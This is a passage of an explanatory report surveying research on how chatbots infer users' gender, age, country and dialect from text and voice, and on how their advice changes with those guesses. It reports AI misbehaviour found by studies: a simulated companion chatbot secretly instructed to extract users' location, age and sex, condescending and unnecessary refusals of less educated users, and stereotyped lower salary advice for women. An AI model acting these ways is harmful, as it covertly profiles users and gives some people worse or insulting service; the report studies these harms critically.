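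A chatbot seldom needs to guess a user's gender. It can address users as "you", use a full name instead of a title, and ask for the title if a letter or form requires it. The EU's top court has ruled on whether a company may insist on a title at all. Guessing is riskier in letters about other people. Someone who asks for a reference for a colleague called Andrea may not notice that every "she" should be "he" until the colleague reads the letter. A sensible draft would avoid pronouns or leave them for the user to fill in.

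Even a correct guess can expose a user. For instance, a chatbot might work out from an old photograph and a new name that she is transgender, and mention it where others can see.

A wrong guess could do the most damage in health advice, because nobody notices a question the chatbot failed to ask. Suppose Michael, a transgender man, describes sharp pain low in his abdomen. A chatbot that assumes from his name that he cannot be pregnant may suggest appendicitis and leave out ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous condition in which an embryo grows outside the womb. Correctly guessing that Michael is a man would lead to the same omission. The chatbot should ask him directly whether he could be pregnant, while telling him to get urgent care.

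## What a language model can infer from a conversation

Users can reveal a lot to a chatbot without giving their names. People's words vary with who they are, and a language model has learned many of these patterns from its training text. For example, someone who writes "quid" will probably go on to use British spelling. The model can therefore guess a user's age or gender without a separate classifier.

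### Direct traces and stereotyped associations

Suppose a user writes, "My Year 11 mocks start Monday and my Linux laptop won't print." In England, Year 11 is the school year in which pupils turn 16, and mocks are practice exams, so the writer is probably 15 or 16 and living in England. People tend to write "Year 11 mocks" because they are that age and live there, which makes the phrase a direct trace of both traits, though a teacher might write it too.

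The model may also guess that the writer is a boy because Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, appears alongside men more often in its training text. This is a stereotyped association. Some such associations are statistically sound. Suppose that half of a chatbot's Year 11 users are boys, and that 8 in 1,000 boys and 2 in 1,000 girls mention Linux. Then

P(boy | mentions Linux) = (0.008 × 0.5) / (0.008 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.5) = 0.8

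If four in five children who mention Linux are boys, a model that always guesses "boy" will be right 80% of the time but wrong about every girl in the group. If one of those girls keeps asking about her laptop, the evidence that she is a boy seems to grow. The model also has no access to the real rates, only to what people have written, which may exaggerate the difference between boys and girls.

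Deleting "Year 11 mocks" would remove the best evidence of the writer's age and country but leave the guess about gender untouched.

### Reading Reddit profiles

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first broad test of this ability in *Beyond Memorization*. They read 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, to identify eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for up to three guesses per attribute. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its first-guess accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

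The researchers did not know the Reddit users, so they counted a guess as correct if it matched a careful human reader's. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and scored only the 1,066 attributes that the readers felt fairly sure about, roughly a quarter of the 520 users' 4,160. GPT-4's 85.5% therefore measures how well it reads clues that people can also find, and it might do much worse on a randomly chosen user. The larger change was in expense and speed, since the models needed about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers did.

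Deleting obvious clues only partly prevented these inferences. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy across the attributes tested fell by 41 percentage points where the clue had been easiest for human readers, but by only 8 where it had been hardest. A tool that looks for place names would leave in indirect clues to location, such as "hook turn".

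The researchers also simulated a chatbot that posed as a friendly companion but had secret instructions to learn where the user lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed 59.2% of the facts correctly.

Later work has moved from public posts to assistants that remember their users. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a model reads an agent's accumulated notes on a user after every five sessions and fills in 24 facts about that user, with the option to answer "undetermined". *InferPriv* (2026) examines what an assistant may reveal to other people. The assistant drafts a message using stored memories of the user, and a second model, which sees only the draft, guesses the sender's attributes. For example, a request for a low-salt meal might suggest a heart condition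 to the recipient. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) studies how users judge inferences drawn from their own chat histories.

### Chat histories without the self-descriptions

People use chatbots for their own tasks rather than to write for strangers, as they do on Reddit. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The participants donated their histories in February 2026 and gave their age, gender and country, so the researchers could check guesses against the participants' own answers.

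The original collection contained 1.24 million messages, and 34.5% of them included personal information. The median user first disclosed any within the first 14% of their history. Work and education were the most common subjects, and users seldom stated their age or gender.

Zaman and Garimella then used Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, to find and remove messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They gave the same model the remaining messages and asked it to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country. Because one model did both jobs, the guesser was no more capable than the filter.

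The guesses were scored with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is how often the model is right when it guesses that someone belongs to a group, and recall is the share of the group's members that it correctly identifies.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model labelled 237 users as women and was right about 181 of them, a precision of 76%. The study included 360 women, so the model's recall was 50%. Together these give an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score for men was 0.84, and the average of the two, weighted by the number of people in each group, was 0.76.

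The table compares the model with two baselines. One always guesses the largest group. The other is XGBoost, a standard statistical method, which the researchers trained on word frequencies, writing style and topics.

| Trait | Always the largest group | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

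The language model, Llama, inferred age only slightly better than XGBoost, which used word statistics. But XGBoost was trained on other users in the study, labeled with their ages, while Llama was given no such examples. Anyone with chat histories could therefore use Llama to infer age about as well without first collecting people's ages.

The score for country, 0.86, is the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. Many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, which the filter did not remove. Zaman and Garimella say in their introduction that software removed named entities such as places, but in their methods section they say they used it only to count disclosures. If place names stayed in, some of the score comes from users mentioning where they live.

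None of the users were under 18, so the study can't show whether a model can tell a 17-year-old from an adult, which is the hardest part of ChatGPT's age prediction. The model did best on users aged 18 to 24, placing 69% of them in the right bracket. It did not identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

### Why the model identified men sooner

To find out how much conversation the model needed, Zaman and Garimella gave it the first 5% of each history, then 10%, and so on up to the whole. They recorded the point at which its guess became correct and stayed correct. The median was 5% for gender and country, and 70% for age. For gender and country, the model may have needed even less than 5%, the smallest portion they tested. But the histories averaged roughly a thousand messages before filtering, so 5% could still mean dozens of messages.

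On average, the model needed 21% of the history to classify men correctly and 37% to classify women correctly. These averages exclude everyone it never classified correctly, including half of the women.

The model seems to have tended to guess "male" unless it found evidence otherwise, so its higher accuracy for men doesn't necessarily mean that they revealed more about themselves. A program that always answered "male" would identify every man and no women. With a quarter of the history, the model was right about roughly 90% of the men and 46% of the women. With the full history, it was right about 89% and 50%, so four times as much text improved its accuracy for women only slightly.

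Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes, which suggest why the guesses were skewed. The model treated technical subjects such as Linux, programming and finance as signs that a user was male, technical skill as a sign of being Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and an interest in current software as a sign of youth. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, but the errors were consistent with these stereotypes. The model misidentified 165 women as men and only 56 men as women, although the study included nearly twice as many men as women. It guessed a country outside the study in 124 cases, and 113 of those guesses were the United States or Britain.

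The paper's introduction goes further and says that the model mistook about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. That can't be right, because the model made about 140 errors on those two groups but answered "United States" or "United Kingdom" only 113 times in the whole study. It also labelled about 60 people from other countries as Indian, possibly including many of the Pakistanis.

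More text could make the guesses worse. Accuracy for Brazilians fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it, while accuracy for Indians rose from 85% to 95%.

Chat histories were about as revealing as the Google and YouTube histories that Zaman and Garimella also had for 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses of age, education and voting preference, with F1 scores of 0.54, 0.78 and 0.52. YouTube searches were better for religion, at 0.83 against 0.71, because people searched for particular prayers and rituals. ChatGPT logs scored 0.88 for gender, but 174 of the 212 participants were men, so answering "male" every time would have scored 0.74.

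### Questions that contain no clues

If a model guesses partly from stereotypes, it should be able to guess even when the text contains no direct traces of the writer's traits. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 19 models 212 neutral questions about subjects such as finance, health, travel and technology, and asking for the writer's gender and race. One was how tech start-ups secure funding. Nobody could know the right answers, so the audit measured how often a model committed to an answer, not how often it was correct.

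Models differed widely in how often they guessed. GPT-4.1 named a gender and a race for every question, and the gender was male 92% of the time. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, named a gender for only 3% of questions. Alibaba's larger Qwen models guessed much less often than its smaller ones. In a later version of the paper, which also covers income, education and urban or rural residence, GPT-5 almost always declined to guess.

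Most models defaulted to "male" and "white", but tended to choose "female" for questions about caring, teaching or hospitality. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Black" more often than the others, typically for questions about social justice or diversity. When asked who would want tips for travelling alone, Phi-4-mini chose "female" and "white", on the grounds that women worry more about safety and white people are freer to travel.

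These rates are weaker evidence of how models normally behave than they seem, because the instructions allowed only "male" or "female" and "white" or "Black" as answers. A model that answered every question was following the instructions, and GPT-4.1 often wrote that there were no clues before choosing anyway. The direction of the guesses is better evidence, because a model with no lean would not pick "male" 92% of the time when forced to choose.

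To reduce this guessing, Panda and colleagues added "unknown" to the options and told the models not to rely on stereotypes. Most models then guessed far less, although the Llama models and the smallest Qwen models did not improve in the same way. Because the two changes were made together, the extra option may explain more of the drop than the warning does. Either way, a developer who needs a model to fill in a user profile should let it leave fields blank.

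### What a voice adds

Speakers can't easily hide their pitch or accent the way writers can avoid mentioning their school. Many newer chatbots process the sound of speech directly instead of working from a transcript. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to infer twelve attributes, including age, accent, health, income and marital status, from recordings. The most successful system paired a model that processes sound with a text model that sent it follow-up questions and checked its reasoning. It outperformed sound models alone by 9.8% to 40.7% and text models alone by 15.5% to 23.5%.

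Some of the recordings came from television dramas, and the characters' traits served as the right answers. Casting directors and actors choose voices that audiences will associate with a rich man or a nervous one, so a model that has learned the audience's stereotypes would do well on these recordings but might do worse on real people.

Gender is usually the easiest trait to infer from a voice, though not for every model. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports accuracy of 98.3% for Qwen3-Omni, 78.3% for OmniVinci and 50% (chance level) for LFM2-Audio. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four models on two sets of recordings. On the longer recordings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the gender of 99.6% of speakers correctly, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal labelled nearly everyone female and identified only 1.7%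 of the men correctly.

Age is much harder to infer. The table gives Elobaid's results for short clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings. An estimate counted as correct if it was within five years of the speaker's age, and each group had 120 clips.

| Speakers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3n | Phi-4 Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age right, 18–29 | 25.0% | 67.5% | 43.3% | 77.5% |
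| Age right, 30–39 | 90.0% | 45.8% | 53.3% | 69.2% |
| Age right, 40–49 | 31.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 28.3% |
| Age right, 50 and over | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Gender right, women | 80.0% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 90.8% |
| Gender right, men | 90.0% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 84.2% |

Gemini's 90% accuracy for people in their thirties does not show skill, because it answered "35" for almost half of all speakers, whatever their age. On the longer recordings it tended to guess younger ages instead, and correctly placed 95% of speakers under 30 but no more than 26% of any older group.

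*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models and also found that age was harder to recognise than gender, with elderly speakers the hardest group overall. But newer models may be improving, since Qwen3-Omni recognised both children and elderly people substantially better than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni.

The results on accent seem to conflict. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, three models together identified the right accent 19.4% of the time, barely better than the 16.7% expected by chance with six accents. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 59% to 85% for five models, but it used the speaker's nationality as the right answer, and 64% of its speakers were American, so a model could score 64% by always answering "American". *The Voice Behind the Words* used only 180 recordings,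 but it had equal numbers of each accent, so it is more informative about people with less common accents.

The evidence on emotion is thinner. *The Model Hears You* (2025) describes tests of whether GPT-4o can infer a speaker's emotional state, gender and identity from voice alone. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) gives figures, but for an attacker who studies how a speech recogniser changes after training on someone's voice. With OpenAI's Whisper, the attacker could tell calm from angry speakers 83% of the time and happy from sad ones 75% of the time. With two other recognisers, the attacker often did little better than chance. Age was easier to recover than gender in this attack, whereas the reverse is true when a model infers them from a recording.

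As with faces, inferring traits from a voice is a separate task from recognising the person. Thebaud and colleagues asked models whether two recordings came from the same speaker. GPT-4o's audio model identified gender correctly 97% of the time, but its error rate for matching speakers was about 23% on the standard set of pairs, compared with 0.9% for a dedicated system.

### Guessing when nobody asks

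In nearly all these experiments, researchers told the model to guess users' traits. Zaman and Garimella's instructions began by calling it "an expert demographic predictor". Their results show what a model can infer from a chat history when instructed to, but not whether ChatGPT infers a user's gender while helping them fix a printer, or uses that inference.

Anyone who holds stored conversations needs only a model capable of these inferences to profile the users. An advertiser, or a researcher who has received supposedly anonymous logs, can run the same instructions over thousands of histories, and the users would not see any change in their chats. The model's safeguards may not prevent this. When Staab and colleagues asked models to profile people in 2023, Meta's models refused no requests and Google's refused 10.7%, some apparently because the comments mentioned subjects such as domestic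 violence.

Ambilduke and colleagues separately tested whether models can recognise a speaker's traits and how those traits affect the models' responses. They asked each model to name the speaker's age group or gender, then to adapt an answer to the speaker, and finally to do tasks for which the speaker's traits were irrelevant. Most models often recognised the trait but adapted to it poorly when asked. They still made stereotyped choices about women and elderly people on the tasks where the traits were irrelevant. Much of this stereotyping remained when the researchers replaced the recording with a transcript, so it can't all have come from the speaker's voice.

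A model's silence about a trait is equally hard to interpret. Thebaud and colleagues instructed models to consider each speaker's gender and accent, but one model, Kimi-Audio, never mentioned either. It may have been unable to infer them, or it may have inferred them without writing them down.

A user can't find out for certain what a chatbot has guessed about her by asking it. The chatbot will compose an answer from the conversation so far, much as the models did for the researchers. That answer may include a trait that had no effect on its earlier replies, or omit one that did. If it calls her a man, she can at least correct it for the rest of that conversation. She can't do that if a company asks a model the same question about her stored history and never shows her the answer.

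## Answers and offers that change with the guessed user

A language model may be able to guess a user's gender without the guess changing its answers. Researchers test whether the answers change by comparing them. The results conflict more than the papers' titles suggest, partly because each experiment signals the user's traits differently.

### One request, two names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports a matched-pair test of OpenAI's own models that changed only the user's name. In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT generally picked one meaning, and how often it picked each depended on the user's name.

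Suppose Mary and John send the same request, and Mary gets ideas for a nursery class while John gets ideas for circuits. That is stereotyping, because nothing in the request favoured either meaning. If only the greeting had differed, "Hi Mary" or "Hi John", the adaptation would have been harmless. A user gets worse service if the answer has more mistakes or less detail, or if the request is refused. A check on quality alone would miss the stereotype, because Mary's list might be excellent for a nursery teacher.

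Because answers also vary by chance, Eloundou and colleagues subtract the pairs that run the other way:

net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

If 60 of 1,000 pairs fit the stereotype and 52 reverse it, the net rate is 0.8%. Small changes in wording can also alter the result. The difference between the names disappeared when the request was for "some" projects instead of "5". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) makes a similar point in its title and describes a way to generate varied questions for medical chatbots.

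### Names and salaries

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the OpenAI team replayed the first messages of real chats under different names, covering two genders, four racial groups and six models. It then had a language model compare the answers. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to randomly chosen English requests. They were most common in story writing, where the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on all tasks. The team found no significant difference in accuracy or other measures of quality by gender or race.

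The average includes many requests where a name could hardly matter, such as "What is 44:4". The results for race are less reliable, because human raters agreed less with the language model about racial stereotypes than about gender stereotypes. The chats are private, so outsiders can't repeat the study on the same data.

Salary advice is a more sensitive test, because researchers can detect small shifts by averaging the numbers. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations on behalf of men and women with the same qualifications. In the larger of their two experiments, four models each recommended a salary target and ranked 25 other terms a candidate might negotiate.

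All four models tested (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude. The models also tended to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, though no query mentioned children or a wish for flexible hours. Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with caregivers and which with breadwinners. The models' rankings followed these associations closely, with a correlation of −0.71.

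This is strong evidence that the models give stereotyped advice, but weaker evidence that they act on silent guesses. The experiment signalled gender with first names and matching pronouns, which leave little to guess, and the smaller experiment included it explicitly in the queries. All the names were stereotypically White. The researchers didn't observe anyone negotiating, so they can't say how much money the advice costs women. The average gap across the four models was $5,820. If a woman asked for and got that much less than a male colleague, and both then had raises of 3% a year, she would have earned about $67,000 less than him after ten years.

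Other hiring tests have had different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models judge paired résumés, including 24,024 pairs per model to test for racial bias. Only one model favoured applicants with White-sounding names, and it also favoured men. But the models were judging applicants for an employer, not helping a user with a question about her own salary. A model that treats women fairly as applicants could still advise female users to ask for lower salaries.

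### Health, law and benefits

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 with more natural cues than names and pronouns, which people do not usually give when they start talking to a chatbot. They took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had given their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They then added a new question, worded identically for everyone, to the end of each conversation and had the models answer it.

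One set of questions was about whether a symptom needed medical attention. A doctor had checked that the right answers didn't depend on the patient's demographic traits, but Llama's answers still differed between Black and White users on a little under half of the questions. Both models were generally more likely to send non-White users to a doctor, except those of mixed ethnicity, and less likely to send older users. Both were also less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for government benefits.

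These differences are smaller than they sound. The researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model's answers were least certain, where a slight nudge can change the answer. Most of the average shifts by gender and ethnicity were no more than about 0.1 in log odds, which turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 52.5%. The largest salary gap was just over $400.

The title also overstates the role of "the way you talk". The conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated who they were. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the results provide little evidence about Black Americans.

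In the Oxford experiment, Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries for women than for men, which directly contradicts Born and colleagues. The two studies may have used different versions of Llama, and they also gave it different cues. A woman's earlier conversation may suggest her occupation or education as well as her gender, while "Emily" and "she" mainly suggest her gender. A developer who corrects how a model responds to names therefore can't assume that this also corrects how it responds to conversation.

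### Dialect

The best-known experiment on dialect, reported in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), adapted a method in which listeners rate recordings in two dialects. The researchers gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. In one pair, the tweets begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The models then had to predict what kind of person was speaking, and the prompts did not mention race.

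Twelve models, including GPT-4, assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of other speakers. In hypothetical murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of African American English speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of other speakers. When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-4's top associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". Training with human feedback had improved what the models said about race without removing their prejudice against the dialect.

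Nobody should run a trial this way, and the models are now old. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) repeated the method on ten open models, with 260 sentences and three housing situations, and added two kinds of Nigerian English. The table shows their average scores, converted to the change in the probability of negative and positive words compared with standard American English.

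| Dialect | Words | Tenant | Neighbour | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | Negative | +3% | +24% | +22% |
| | Positive | −20% | −9% | −5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Negative | +20% | +9% | +12% |
| | Positive | +10% | +7% | +7% |
| Nigerian Standard English | Negative | −7% | −21% | −16% |
| | Positive | +17% | −2% | +2% |

The models showed consistent prejudice against African American English, with more negative words and fewer positive ones in all three situations. The evidence of prejudice against Nigerian Pidgin is weaker, because positive words also became more likely. For a possible roommate, "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely by almost the same amount. But the models were more than twice as likely to call a neighbour "foreign" if the neighbour wrote in Pidgin.

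Abdullah and Orji also conclude that the models penalise Nigerian Standard English in neighbours and roommates. Their figures suggest otherwise, since negative words became less likely in both situations and positive ones hardly changed. All these effects are small, and replacing the dialect with a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue, produced shifts that were only modestly smaller. The study measured word probabilities, so it can't show whether a letting agency's chatbot would turn anyone away.

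### Poorer answers for less educated users

Language models in 2024 seemed to give some users worse answers to factual questions. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. GPT-4's accuracy on the science questions barely changed.

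Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

The biographies told the models about the users' education and language, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some were caricatures. A later study, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), varied the writing instead. A model translated Chinese users' real requests into English at several levels of fluency, and 34 open models answered the same 5,000 versions. When one aspect of the English, such as spelling or vocabulary, improved by one point on a scale of one to four, the answers' scores generally rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.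 Making a model ten times larger raised them by about 0.21 points.

A model can give a poorer answer to awkward English without guessing anything about the writer. The clarity and detail of the request made one of the biggest differences, and a vague request is harder for anybody to answer. This problem therefore needs a different remedy from stereotyping. A chatbot that asked what the user meant might help a Chinese speaker more than one that ignored every sign of where they came from. The evidence is limited because a language model did the scoring, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.55.

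Refusals also differ depending on whether a user states a trait or implies it. Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two open models in *Dialect vs Demographics*. Users who said they were Black got more refusals, but a request phrased in African American English got fewer than one in standard English. The second finding is weak evidence about real speakers because the dialect appeared only in a short invented instruction. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) also found more unnecessary refusals when a prompt specified certain identities, including both "Black" and "White", so some models seem to react to any mention of race. The choice of model mattered far more than the identity.

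### Politics and memory

A chatbot with a memory can carry an inference from one conversation into the next. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this with new ChatGPT accounts. They gave one invented user conservative views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and another liberal views on the same subjects. They stored these views either in ChatGPT's memory or in its custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves, and never named a party. They then opened fresh chats and asked eight questions on other subjects.

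When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing border barriers and enforcing immigration laws to the conservative user with custom instructions. It suggested clean energy and automatic voter registration to the liberal user. Neither user had mentioned immigration or energy, so ChatGPT had apparently inferred their broader politics from four opinions. Its answers about the effects of climate change were similar, and its choice of news stories showed no political pattern.

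For most questions the researchers collected only one answer from each account, which makes it hard to tell whether differences came from the user's politics or from chance. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The conservative user's two sets of answers, one from memory and one from custom instructions, had an average similarity of 0.23. The conservative and liberal answers from memory scored 0.24. By this measure, two answers to the same conservative were no more alike than an answer to the conservative and one to the liberal. The border barriers example is better evidence than the statistics, but a convincing test would repeat each question many times.

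ChatGPT also saved the liberal user's views to memory more readily than the conservative user's. It saved the liberal user's support for abortion rights after eight messages, then saved the next two opinions at once. It saved nothing at first from the conservative user's eleven messages in favour of gun rights, and it saved that user's views on diversity programmes and vaccines only after the researchers told it to "remember" them. With only one account on each side, this difference could be an accident of the conversations. Users can view and delete saved memories, but OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT selects what else to use from past chats.

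Some models may also agree more readily with certain people. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of chatbots in conversations with vulnerable users, GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than with men's. The paper labels this result exploratory. It is one of 518 comparisons, about 26 of which would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. Character.AI's responses to users in distress did not vary significantly between groups.

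### Recommendations, tools and adverts

A guess about the user can have a larger effect when a system chooses something for them. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested film recommendations from five fairly small models. They wrote 50 sets of matched conversations in which the user mentioned a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and then asked for five films. All five models changed their recommendations when the cues suggested that the user was Black or a child, but none did when the cues suggested that the user was White. The most likely explanation is that the models already recommend films to an unknown user as if they were White.

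An assistant that acts on a guess about its user could do more harm when searching for jobs than when recommending films. For example, it could add "part-time" or "remote" to a woman's search. She would see a list of real vacancies, with no sign that others had been excluded. Born and colleagues tested advice rather than searches, so their results make this harm plausible but don't demonstrate it.

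Some advertising already depends on what people tell an AI. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they see. In its example, someone who chats about hiking may later see adverts for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show adverts. The change did not at first apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

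That list omits age and gender. A list of topics also misses indirect evidence. For example, a user who asks where to buy a kosher cookbook is asking about shopping, but the question may reveal her religion. Meta's announcement did not explain how it would separate the topic of a question from what it reveals about the user.

OpenAI set out its advertising rules in January 2026, before testing adverts in the United States. It promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Adverts would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics, and users could turn off personalization. These rules do not stop OpenAI from matching adverts to a user based on what it has inferred from chats about other subjects.

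In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that firms selling pricing tools could use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history to set individual prices. A chatbot's guess about a user's income could be another such detail. None of the chatbot experiments described above tested prices, so there is no error rate or average overcharge to report.

### When adapting helps

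Treating everyone alike can also give people worse answers. An 80-year-old who has hit her head needs more cautious advice than a healthy 25-year-old. People also describe the same illness in different ways. In *BayesBench* (2026), models had to judge the urgency of 1,390 medical cases from messages by simulated patients, some of whom exaggerated or played down their symptoms. The models could infer a patient's style but did not reliably use it to correct their judgement. A chatbot that took a stoical patient's "bit of chest tightness" at face value could miss an emergency.

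Eloundou and colleagues give the basic argument on each side. Adapting to a user's likely traits could serve users better on average, but nobody can reliably infer those traits from a name. If a right guess brings a benefit b, a wrong one does damage c, and the guess is right with probability p, adapting is better on average than leaving the answer alone when

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong guess does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should guess only when it is more than 80% sure. It can be much less sure when guessing that a user prefers British spelling, because a wrong guess does almost no harm. Guessing that a patient can't be pregnant is usually too risky, and the chatbot can ask in one sentence.

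A weakness of the formula is that it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Typical members of a group get the gains, while the same atypical members bear the losses repeatedly. For example, a woman who wants the highest salary she can get may receive advice about parental leave every time she asks about a job, so the average understates her reason to object.

Models are also often bad at adapting, even when users might welcome it. Ambilduke and colleagues found that speech moved models' answers towards ones suited to a child, and that no model adapted successfully to both children and adults from the voice alone. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) finds that models recognise features of the dialect but overwhelmingly reply in mainstream English. Telling models to imitate the dialect is a poor solution, because earlier research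 cited in the paper found that they then understood less and stereotyped more.

A sensible rule would let a chatbot adapt freely to what users say they want, but require it to ask before relying on a guess about a sensitive trait. This rule lacks long-term evidence. *Tailored to you* (2026) examines how personalised models affect people over time, but it covers only traits that participants stated, and it calls the effect of inferred traits "an important gap".

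### One user sees one answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request and gets a reasonable figure. She can't tell whether a man with her qualifications would have got a higher one. Born and colleagues point out that stereotyped advice can escape notice because it looks like the personal service the chatbot is supposed to provide. For example, a suggestion that she ask for flexible hours seems considerate.

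A woman who compared her salary figure with one man's would learn little about whether the model was biased. Born and colleagues found gaps between men's and women's figures of 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of the answers), depending on the model. If the answers follow a bell curve, a man's figure would be higher than a woman's in 54% of random pairs at the smallest gap and 65% at the largest, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

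She could test the chatbot herself by asking under a man's name and a woman's name. Assuming the same spread of answers, she would need about 50 answers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the most biased model by this measure, and about 800 in the least biased. She would also have to switch off the chatbot's memory, because stored details could reveal who was asking.

Companies and researchers can run thousands of pairs cheaply, so in practice the job of finding these errors falls to them. Eloundou and colleagues published how OpenAI's models receive custom instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with other names or whole invented profiles.

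## The model's internal picture of its user

A user who compares hundreds of a chatbot's answers may find that they differ for men and women, but the comparison won't show her what the model has guessed about her. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can check more directly by examining the numbers it computes while it processes her messages. If those numbers contain a guess about her gender, a chatbot could show her the guess and let her change it.

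### Reading a trait from activations

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. Some weighted combination of them may be high when a conversation suggests the user is a woman and low when it suggests a man, even though nobody designed any of the numbers to represent gender.

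A linear probe is a simple classifier that searches for such a combination. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read four traits from Llama 2:

1. They collected conversations with users of known traits. Real ones were scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.
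2. They added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or another trait) to the end of each conversation, ran it through Llama 2, and recorded the activations at the last token.
3. They trained the probes on 80% of the conversations, adjusting the weights until the output matched the assigned traits as closely as possible.
4. They tested the probes on the other 20%.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

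p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))
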